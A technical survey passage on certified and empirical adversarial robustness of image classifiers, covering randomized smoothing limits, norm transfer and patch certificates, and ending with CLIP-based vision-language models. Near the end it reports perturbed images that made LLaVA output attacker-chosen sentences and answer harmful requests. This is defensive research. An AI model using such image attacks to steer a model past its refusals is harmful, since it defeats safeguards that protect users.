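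An attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified ball. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.6 is within the radius of 0.64 but can lower p to about 0.53. With 100 votes, a split of 53 to 47 is too close to establish a winner, so the system abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong answer from g but doesn't ensure that the system answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

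The sampling also has at most a 0.1% chance per picture of producing a radius that is too large, so a test set of 10,000 pictures could contain up to ten such errors on average. This is a small problem compared with the others, because an overestimated radius doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists, and an error on one run is unlikely to recur with fresh noise. Lowering the failure probability also barely changes certified accuracy.

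### Why L-infinity radii shrink

Gaussian smoothing gives L2 radii, while most attack tests use L-infinity. The simplest conversion divides the L2 radius by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, because changing every value by ε produces an L2 change of ε√d.

This works well for small images and small radii. On CIFAR-10, Salman's best network had 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 86.2% clean accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the best ReLU network in the earlier table of deterministic certificates, although some of Salman's networks used extra data. But because √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10, an L∞ radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. At that radius, Salman's networks have about 25% certified accuracy, well below AD-CERT's 35.84% and SortNet's 40.39%.

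For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the standard attack radius of 4/255 becomes an L2 radius of 6.1. At σ = 1, a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy samples certifies an L2 radius of only 3.8. A smoothed classifier with that much noise therefore can't certify any picture at the radius that RobustBench uses.

Three teams showed in 2020 that replacing Gaussian noise with some other kind can't fix this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove a limit for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two labels, no such noise can guarantee an L-infinity radius larger than

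σ/(2√2·√d) · (1/√(1−p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. Independent noise largely cancels in this sum, leaving a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by the full εd. This shift outweighs the noise once ε is a modest multiple of σ/√d.

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit on the radius for an ImageNet picture is 0.73 of a brightness level, and Gaussian noise achieves 0.42. Pixel values in a stored picture can only change by whole levels, so neither radius covers any possible change to the picture.

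In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow noise that is correlated between pixels. They prove that certifying a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to the input dimension d on at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that Gaussian smoothing, with the certified L2 radius divided by √d, is almost the best possible method. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) also let the noise depend on the image. Their theorem covers every method that uses only the label probabilities and keeps enough information to tell distant images apart.

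### Ways around the barrier

Yang and colleagues point out two gaps in their result. A method could rule out worst cases such as the sum classifier by collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote shares. One existing algorithm does this, but it is 100 times slower. The theorem also concerns two classes, so it might not apply to a method that used the votes for all the labels together. It does apply to current methods, which compare only the top two.

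Cohen's team had already replied differently, arguing that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 picture into a 56-by-56 one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger picture can carry four times as much noise and remain as recognisable. Its √d is also four times as large, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. This is a good answer to the claim that high resolution in itself ruins smoothing, but it doesn't increase the radius.

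For Gaussian noise, a bound on the L2 radius by Wu and colleagues stays at about 5σ at any resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) relies on this bound to suggest that L2 radii shrink with dimension too. The bound equals 5/√d times a typical length of the noise vector, but for Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel. The bound shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as pixels are added.

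### Cheap certificates that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes replacing the computationally intensive vote with a single test of the network's confidence. The method, ProxC, adds noise to the image once and approves the answer if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold λ, and the main difficulty is choosing λ.

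To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. They then look for the lowest threshold at which the quicker test rarely approves a picture that the full certificate rejected. They aim for an attacker to be able to get a changed answer wrongly approved at most 5% of the time, on average over future pictures.

The threshold has to be stricter than 5% on the calibration pictures because an attack can raise the chance of approval. By the same formula as before, a change of length r can raise a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) to at most 5%. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this starting value is 2.7%. With 500 calibration pictures, the cheap test may then approve 12 that lack a full certificate. (The calculation also counts one imaginary failure, to allow for the unseen picture.)

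At r = 0.75 the permitted rate is only 0.08%. The imaginary failure alone contributes 1/501, or 0.2%, so no useful threshold exists, and the basic method has no results at that radius in the table of certified accuracies below. A version with much more sampling during calibration can produce results there.

| L2 radius, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Full smoothing | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
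| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | – |

Full smoothing used 2,000 runs of the network per picture here, about 39 times as many as ProxC, which uses one run for the approval and 50 to choose the label by vote. At the smallest radius, ProxC's figure is higher than the 41.2% of the largest LipNeXt, but the two guarantees are very different.

LipNeXt's certificate holds for each picture that receives one. Cohen's holds for each picture with at least 99.9% probability, and the only randomness is in the noise that the defender draws. ProxC's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it also averages over pictures. Suppose that 2% of a system's pictures show ambulances, and that the low-compute test wrongly approves every attacked ambulance but makes no other mistakes. The average error is 2%, so the 5% guarantee holds, but it doesn't protect ambulances, and an attacker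 who knows this will target them.

The 5% is also a share of all pictures, not of the approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of the pictures, so the guarantee allows about one approval in six to be false. The measured error was much lower, at 0.26% of all pictures. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a single unlucky set can exceed the limit, as happened in one test with an error of 5.79%. It assumes that future pictures, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration pictures.

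Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend the method for jobs that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. They also offer a fallback mode, which runs the full certificate on any picture that fails the quick test. Individual pictures still have no guarantee, because the fallback doesn't run the full certificate on those that pass. At a radius of 0.14, 72.35% of the pictures passed with the fallback, while full smoothing certified 70.06%. The extra 2.29% are pictures that failed the full certificate.

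## Perturbations that were not in training or in the certificate

Most of the certificates described so far cover a ball in one norm, but an attacker can measure changes in another norm or ignore norms entirely. Some protection carries over, because every ball contains a smaller ball in each of the other norms. A certificate implies nothing outside its ball, and only experiments can show whether the network also resists other changes.

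### From one norm to another

An L2 certificate of radius r, whether from smoothing or another method, covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. A radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 covers just under 2/255, and a radius of 1 on 224×224 ImageNet images covers about 0.7/255, which is less than one brightness level.

The opposite conversion loses just as much. An attacker with an L2 budget can spend all of it on one colour value, so an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 8/255, or 0.031. The L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes, allows even more concentrated attacks. These are the guaranteed conversions for CIFAR-10 at radii that researchers often use:

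| Certificate | L-infinity changes covered | L2 changes covered | L1 changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Linear classifiers do better than this. If the score is s and the weights are w, the exact radii are s/‖w‖₁ for L-infinity, s/‖w‖₂ for L2 and s/‖w‖∞ for L1. Because ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, the L2 radius is at least the square root of the product of the other two. The earlier 1,000-pixel classifier has an L-infinity radius of 0.03 and an L1 radius of 0.3/0.01 = 30. The square root of their product is 0.95, which is exactly its L2 radius.

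By the same rule, a linear classifier certified for L-infinity changes up to 8/255 and L1 changes up to 12 is robust to L2 changes up to 0.61, well above the 0.22 in the table. A deep network gets this larger certified radius only if the verifier finds a single linear lower bound that is positive on both balls and valid for every weighted average of a change from one ball and a change from the other.

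Many everyday changes are far larger than certified L2 radii. A certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover brightening a 224-by-224-pixel picture by one level, which has an L2 length of 1.5. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel moves every edge, and a single vertical edge with a contrast of 0.5, running from top to bottom, contributes 13. A 50-by-50-pixel sticker that changes each value beneath it by 0.5 has a length of 43.

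### Where adversarial training carries over

Networks can still resist changes that no certificate covers. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019; revised by Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of this. The researchers trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks at a chosen strength. Three of the attacks use the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The other five warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped texture, with the effect adjusted to fool the network.

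Their score for an attack compares a network with networks trained on that attack. It is the sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that training on the attack achieved at those strengths, times 100. The last column averages this score over L1 and the five attacks that don't use a norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Average score on the six attacks |
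|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against attacks not used in training. L-infinity training at 4/255 tripled the average score and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Training at 32/255 improved the L-infinity score further but made the network worse against the six other attacks. Testing only with L-infinity attacks would not have revealed this loss. L2 training transferred better, with large gains against every attack except fog.

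These scores are useful for comparing networks, but they overstate how safe the networks are, because each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake. The study also found that AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits instead of adversarial examples, raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

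Recent tests with L1 attacks also show partial transfer. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L1 budget of 4, enough to turn four colour values from black to white. Their success rates for Auto-PGD imply these accuracies on the whole test set:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
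| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 4% |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | L-infinity | 64% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Several norms | 72% |
| PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 80% |

The designs differ, so only the large gap between the ordinary network and the rest is convincing. Shirian and colleagues also limited how far the attack could change any single value. On the ordinary ResNet-18, a limit of 16/255 only reduced the success rate from 96.0% to 92.7%. On the L-infinity-trained transformer, every limit they tried, even 64/255, eliminated more than 5% of Auto-PGD's successes. That makes sense if L-infinity training teaches a network to resist small changes everywhere, forcing the attacker to make large changes to a few values. The evidence is mixed, though, because another L1 attack kept 97% of its successes under the 64/255 limit.

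One of their results shows that attack tests in less familiar norms can miss many adversarial examples. Against an ordinary ImageNet transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of the pictures with no limit on the change to each pixel value, and on 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. Every change that satisfies the limit is also allowed without it, so the attack without the limit must have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the pictures.

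A change in perturbation size can cause problems even when the type of norm stays the same. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) examines CIFAR-10 networks trained at one attack strength and tested at others. In ordinary adversarially trained networks, the class clusters in the last hidden layer break up when the two strengths differ. The paper proposes a network that takes the expected attack strength as an input, and its clusters hold together better when that input is wrong.

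### Which design choices helped

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which choices make robustness carry over when training data are scarce. It covers 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets. The tests include 23 kinds of perturbation: four attacks in each of three norms, and 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

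The best combination was a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which had learned from a labelled version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five test conditions (clean pictures, the three norms and the corruptions). These choices mattered most:

- **Fine-tuning the whole network for 50 epochs.** The best result was about 41% with five epochs, and about 43% when only the final layer was trained.
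- **The TRADES loss.** It trains the network to label the clean picture correctly and to give similar probabilities for the attacked one. It beat training on attacked pictures alone, especially in large networks.
- **Adversarial pretraining, but only on a small budget.** Networks with it took the top three places in both cheaper kinds of fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth.

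Every network in the study was adversarially trained with L-infinity attacks at 4/255, so the study can't show how much adversarial training helped. L-infinity attacks were therefore not an unseen perturbation, although the paper describes all its test conditions as unseen. Networks that did well in one condition usually did well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. Some of this correlation probably reflects how well the networks recognise images in general, since clean accuracy was one of the conditions.

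### Patches

An adversarial patch is a printed sticker or poster that an attacker can place in front of a camera. It covers a small area of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten standard ImageNet classifiers with ten patches that other researchers had designed to fool three of those networks. ResNet-50, which wasn't one of the three, fell from 82.7% accuracy to 60.9%. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, lost only 2.4 points.

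The transformer's result doesn't show that it resists patches in general, because nobody had optimised these patches against a transformer. Adding random impulse noise to the patched pictures reduced accuracy to 12.5% for ResNet-50 and 62.8% for the transformer. Kumar and Agarwal give no accuracies for noise without patches, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the combination. They also didn't test any adversarially trained networks.

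The main experiment tested detectors, which classify whether a picture contains a patch. One detector used features from VGG16, a convolutional network, and was trained on clean pictures and pictures with one particular patch. On ImageNet, it was 98% accurate when the test pictures contained that patch, but only 69% accurate on average with the nine other patches. Using features from a vision transformer raised average accuracy on the other patches to 77%. A detector that scores almost perfectly on known patches may therefore have learned what those patches look like rather than what patches have in common.

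### Training on several norms

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained models on either the average loss over several attacks or the highest loss among them. A year later, Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which merges the attacks into one search. At each step, it tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that increases the loss most. All these methods rely on the future attack lying in one of the norm balls used in training.

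Training on a second norm doesn't necessarily help against attacks that weren't used in training. Kang and colleagues trained networks on L-infinity and L2 attacks together, always using the more damaging of the two. The best average score on their six other attacks was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for training on L2 alone, and the joint training took twice the computation.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, proposed training separate copies of a network, one for each norm, and regularly averaging their weights. The averaged weights then become the new starting point for every copy. A three-copy version adds a copy that trains on clean pictures. They compared the method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack and a set of corrupted pictures that none of the networks had trained on:

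| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% | 75.20% |
| Average loss over both norms | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% | 74.04% |
| MSD | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% | 45.79% |
| Two copies, one per norm | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% | 76.41% |
| Three copies | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% | 77.76% |

The network trained only on L-infinity attacks already resists many L2 attacks of size 0.5, which is sixteen times the L2 radius that a certificate for its training ball would cover. Training on the average loss raised accuracy by about four points under L2 but lowered it by about five under L-infinity. The two-copy version improved accuracy under both norms. On ImageNet, the gains over plain adversarial training were much smaller, at 0.9 points under L-infinity and 1.7 under L2 for a ResNet-50.

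MSD's poor result on corrupted images seems more likely to come from a fault in training or testing than from a real weakness of the method. The same network scored only 48% on another test set, of sequences of changing images, while a larger MSD network scored 86% on that set.

Wang, Mo and colleagues also report a "union" accuracy, but they compute it as the average of the two robust accuracies. The two-copy network scores 55.67% on this measure. If an attacker could choose either norm for each image, the network's accuracy would be at most 46.24%, which is its accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone.

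Certified training could follow the same plan by putting a proved bound for each norm in the loss. A verifier would then have to check each ball, and the certificates would cover every perturbation in any of them. This would remove the doubt about missed attacks within the balls, but it would still rely on the same assumption about the future attack. The linear classifier above suggests that certifying L1 and L-infinity together might also give a useful L2 radius without extra computation.

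### Adding new attacks as they appear

Another approach is to wait for a new attack and then retrain. It depends on the defender being able to recognise the attack, reproduce it and retrain the network before much damage occurs, without undoing its earlier training.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe forgetting as a serious problem in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network on several attacks in turn, for three epochs each, and measured its accuracy against all of them after each one. The changes in accuracy, summed over all pairs of training attack and test attack, came to a net loss of 35.5 percentage points. Training on norm-ball attacks improved robustness to most other kinds of attack, such as blur or fog, but training on most of those other kinds reduced robustness to norm-ball attacks.

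They explain this with a bound on how far the weights can safely move. If R is the average loss over an old and a new attack, an update Δθ is certain not to raise it, to a good approximation, when

‖Δθ‖ < 2‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ.

Here ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient for the new attack, and λ measures how sharply R curves. The network can take a long step when ψ is small, but as ψ approaches 90°, even a short step may do more harm than good. Long training on one attack therefore risks undoing earlier gains, much like the cycle in the two-attack game.

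Mixing old and new attacks works much better. Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network on 21 attacks, and average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to about 52%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.9% to 85.3%, with their own method, which favours attacks that have recently helped most. How the attacks were chosen made little difference on CIFAR-10, where all six methods scored between 51.2% and 52.1%, but the two that computed every attack at each step took about 20 times as long.

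Those averages don't show how many images the network classifies correctly under all 21 attacks, which is what matters when the attacker can choose among them. The final test also contained no new attacks. In a smaller experiment that added the attacks to training a few at a time, accuracy against two of the groups rose clearly when training began to include them. This is a reason to doubt that training on varied attacks, whether they come from a list or a learned attacker, is enough to protect a network against attacks it wasn't trained on.

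### Certificates for patches, brightness and rotation

Some changes that are enormous in any norm are easy to describe in other ways, and this can make them easier to certify. PatchCleanser, one of the patch defences that Kumar and Agarwal list, masks parts of the picture twice. It assumes that there is one patch of at most a known size, and chooses its masks so that at least one of them hides the patch completely, wherever it is. The certificate works as follows:

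1. Take the clean picture and apply every pair of masks. If the classifier gives the right answer each time, the picture gets a certificate.
2. Now suppose an attacker adds a patch. The defence classifies the picture once under each mask. The mask that hides the patch gives the right answer, so if all the answers agree, they are right.
3. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask whose answer is in the minority and adds every other mask on top. It accepts the minority answer only if it never changes.
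4. A wrong answer fails this test, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. A right answer from the mask that hides the patch passes. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer, which must be right.

The proof holds for any change to the pixels under the patch, however large. It fails if the attacker uses two patches far apart, or one larger than the defender expected.

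Brightness is even simpler, because one number describes the change. A smoothed classifier can add the same random amount to every pixel value and take a majority vote over many copies of the picture. An attacker who brightens the picture shifts this random amount, so the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), gives the largest brightness change that is certified not to alter the answer. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, this is 0.26, or 65 brightness levels. On a 224×224 RGB picture, that is an L2 change of 99. The dimension barrier doesn't apply, since the noise has only one dimension, but the certificate covers only shifts that don't clip any pixel value at black or white.

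Rotation also has one parameter, the angle, but it needs a different proof. Fitting a rotated picture back onto the pixel grid blurs it a little, so rotating twice is not quite the same as rotating once by the total angle. One can instead certify many rotated copies, using an L2 radius around each to cover the angles in between. Suppose that rotating a certain picture by one degree provably never moves it by more than an L2 distance of 40, and proportionally less for smaller angles. If every rotated copy has a certified radius of 0.5, steps of 0.025 degrees are small enough, and covering 10 degrees either way takes 801 certificates.

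A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run for each angle. Smoothing with 100,000 votes per angle would need about 80 million runs in total. A 0.1% chance of error per certificate could also add up to 80% over all the angles, so each certificate would need a much stricter error limit.

Fog, snow and changes of style are harder to certify against because no short list of numbers describes all the forms they can take. A certificate could cover every setting of a fog simulator, but it would apply to real fog only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

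### A bound on average error under distribution shift

A guarantee about average error might avoid having to list the possible changes. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose the bound

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ρ · L.

Here "error" means the average of a loss between 0 and 1, and L is a proved limit on how fast the loss can change as the picture changes. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new pictures, which is the smallest average distance the old pictures must move to become the new ones, is at most ρ. The bound also assumes that identical pictures have the same probability of each label in both sets.

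The theorem is false as stated. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is a counterexample. Its output never changes, so the paper's formula gives L = 0, and the bound implies that no shift can increase the error. But if half of the old pictures show cats and only 40% of the new ones do, the error rises from 50% to 60%. The proof wrongly compares the losses at two different pictures as if both had the same mix of labels.

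The bound does hold under the stronger assumption that each new picture is an altered old picture with its original label. This standard result covers unfamiliar kinds of change if they are small on average, but changes to photographs rarely are. Brightening every 224×224 picture by one level can make ρ as large as 1.5. Even with L = 1, which would require a network trained for large margins, the bound then adds 1.5 to an error that can't exceed 1.

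A user would also need to know ρ for future images. Gokavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of ρ from samples get worse as the dimension grows, and their worked example of a shift uses a linear function of a single number. The paper therefore adds no usable guarantee for image classifiers.

### Are norm balls the wrong target?

Shirian and colleagues mention the two main criticisms of norm balls. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that closeness in a norm is not the same as looking similar to a person. In the same year, Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether norm balls describe what real attackers do. The examples above support both criticisms. Shifting a picture by one pixel is a large L2 change that people barely notice, and someone with a printed sticker has no reason to keep the change small.

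Norm balls are usually defended on the grounds that a proof has to cover some defined set and they are a simple one. This justifies having a definition more than it justifies using norm balls every time, because the patch and brightness certificates also cover exactly defined sets, and those sets are closer to things that happen in front of a camera. Norm balls make more sense when an attacker can edit the image file directly, though even then nothing forces the attacker to stay within 8/255.

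Norm-ball robustness is worth having because moderate adversarial training also helped against many attacks outside the ball. But it is a poor measure of general robustness, because at large training radii the L-infinity score and the average score on the other attacks moved in opposite directions.

Even if a list of more realistic sets replaced the norm ball, attackers could still combine changes from different sets. Separate certificates for patches and small pixel changes do not cover an image with both. The rotation proof can cover rotation combined with small pixel changes if the certified radius is larger than the gaps between angles require, since the remainder covers pixel changes at every angle. In general, each combination needs its own proof, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list.

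## Vision-language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model takes its labels, or a question, from the user as text, so each new prompt creates a new system to attack or certify.

### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training on 400 million captioned pictures taught the two encoders to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture x, the user writes a prompt t_k for each label, such as "A photo of a cat", and the model picks the label k with the largest

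cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)),

the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training pictures for the labels.

If a picture's similarity is 0.27 with the cat prompt and 0.22 with the dog prompt, the model answers "cat", and an attacker only has to close a gap of 0.05. The text embeddings stay fixed, so ordinary attacks on image classifiers also work on this kind of model. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 reduced a large CLIP model's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

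LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer in text, use the same image encoder and inherit its weaknesses. Connecting layers pass the encoder's output to a language model. Schlarmann's team tried to make LLaVA output each of six chosen sentences for 25 unrelated pictures. With perturbations of at most 2/255, all 150 attacks produced the exact sentence.

Adversarial images made for OpenFlamingo also worked on LLaVA, although the two have different language models. They reduced LLaVA's CIDEr, a score for how closely its captions match human ones, to 25.5, compared with 115.5 on clean pictures. With a more robust encoder in LLaVA, the score on these images was 115.9. The weakness is therefore mainly in the encoder, and repairing the encoder helps every model that uses it. (AOT and CEMMA, by contrast, train the answering model.)

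### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, the first of these repairs, comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It continues training the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. For an attacked picture z with the correct label y, the loss is

L = −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))/τ) ),

where τ is a scaling constant. This is the cross-entropy of ordinary adversarial training, with similarities to ImageNet's class prompts as the scores. TeCoA's usual light setting, according to *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), is two steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255.

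Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this loss. It uses only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also doesn't constrain the embedding's length, because the cosine depends only on direction, but LLaVA uses the unnormalized embedding.

Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps the embedding of every attacked picture close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one:

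L = max over z in the ball of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖².

Training uses ten-step PGD and two passes through ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The results below give each method's average accuracy, at two training radii, on the 13 datasets that neither method used for training.

| Encoder | Training radius | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
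| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The test used the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. One of them aims at particular wrong labels, and Mao's team had used a weaker, untargeted version of it. Leaving out AutoAttack's other two attacks saves time but may make the robust accuracies slightly too high.

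FARE's main advantage is about seven points of clean accuracy. Its half-point lead in the last column comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31%. Even the original CLIP scores only 52% on PCAM, and FARE scores 50.0% on clean pictures and 50.2% under attack, which is what a model would score by giving every picture the same label.

FARE's loss looks as if it could provide a certificate. By a theorem in the same paper, moving an image's embedding by a distance D changes its cosine similarity with any text by at most 2D/‖φ_orig(x)‖. If D were the true maximum over the perturbation ball, the gap in similarity between two labels could shrink by at most twice that amount. With a gap of 0.05, the predicted label could not change if D were below 1.25% of the original embedding's length.

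However, PGD finds only a lower bound on D, and even this bound is far too large. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measured the squared distance for a smaller FARE encoder, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. It averaged 0.194 under attack, which corresponds to a distance of about 44% of an embedding's length.

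In LLaVA, the FARE encoder trained at radius 4/255 had a caption score of 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 on images attacked at the same radius, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 for TeCoA. None of the 150 attempts to make the model output a chosen sentence succeeded against either encoder. Those attacks ran for 10,000 steps because 500-step attacks had been much less effective, even against the original model. Only an exact copy of the sentence counted as a success, so a close paraphrase would have counted as a failure.

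Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether altered pictures could make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, the FARE encoder reduced the number of harmful answers from 24 out of 40 to 15. The same model gave 13 harmful answers with an unaltered picture, so the encoder removed most of the attack's effect but did not improve the model's poor refusals.

### Newer ways to train the encoder

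Most newer methods also use the original CLIP as a guide, but differ in what they try to preserve. QT-AFT (2025) matches embeddings as FARE does and adds detailed captions. AGFT (2026) replaces the correct label with the original model's own probabilities for all the labels. TRAG, the method of Cui and colleagues, adds a weighted version of FARE's penalty to TeCoA's loss:

L = L_TeCoA + 15 · ΔᵀMΔ.

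Here Δ is the difference between the attacked embedding and the original clean one, both scaled to length 1. FARE penalises drift equally in every direction. TRAG's matrix M gives more weight to directions in which text embeddings move when the text encoder's input changes slightly, since these probably matter for meaning. If two directions have weights of 1.6 and 0.4, a drift of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.016 in the first and 0.004 in the second. Cui's team computes these directions once for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, then combines them for each picture, giving more weight to the names that fit it best.

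They trained and tested a small CLIP at 2/255, using the same two attacks as Schlarmann's team but only 20 steps each. Leaving out ImageNet, which all the methods trained on, their results give these averages for 15 unseen datasets:

| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| AGFT | 56.1% | 33.7% |
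| TRAG | 58.8% | 34.7% |

TRAG has the highest clean and robust accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders, though its clean accuracy is still about seven points below the original CLIP's. When Cui's team replaced its special matrix with the plain squared distance and kept the rest of the training, clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points and robust accuracy by only 0.7, averaged over all 16 datasets. Most of the 5.75-point gain in robust accuracy over FARE therefore comes from other parts of the training, probably the combination of labels with embedding matching.

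*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes poor transfer to ImageNet's narrow labels. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains the model on captioned pictures from the web to match each attacked picture to its own caption better than to the other captions in the batch. The idea is sensible, but in Cui's comparison on web pictures, AdvFLYP scored 29.0% under attack, slightly below FARE's 30.1% and well below TRAG's 35.1%.

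Small leads between methods tested in LLaVA also deserve caution. At 8/255, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports beating FARE by 1.8 in average caption score and 1.4 points in question answering. But at 2/255, FARE's caption score on COCO was 53.6 in Schlarmann's test and 70.1 in Cui's. The choice of attack and test pictures can evidently affect scores much more than the choice between two recent methods.

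### Certifying a question with fixed answers

Suppose a driver-assistance system uses CLIP to classify a traffic light as red, amber or green. Writing one prompt for each colour makes CLIP an ordinary classifier with three labels. Randomized smoothing is the practical way to certify it, because useful sensitivity bounds for transformers are not available. If "red" gets at least 90% of the votes at σ = 0.25, no change to the image with an L2 norm below 0.32 can alter the smoothed answer.

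That guarantee holds only for the exact prompts. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet prompts whose embeddings had cosine similarities above 0.98 and found that the winning label's share of the votes still varied widely. A certificate for "a photo of a red traffic light" therefore doesn't cover "a picture of a red light". Attack tests also depend on wording. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to find adversarial examples that still work after small changes to the text.

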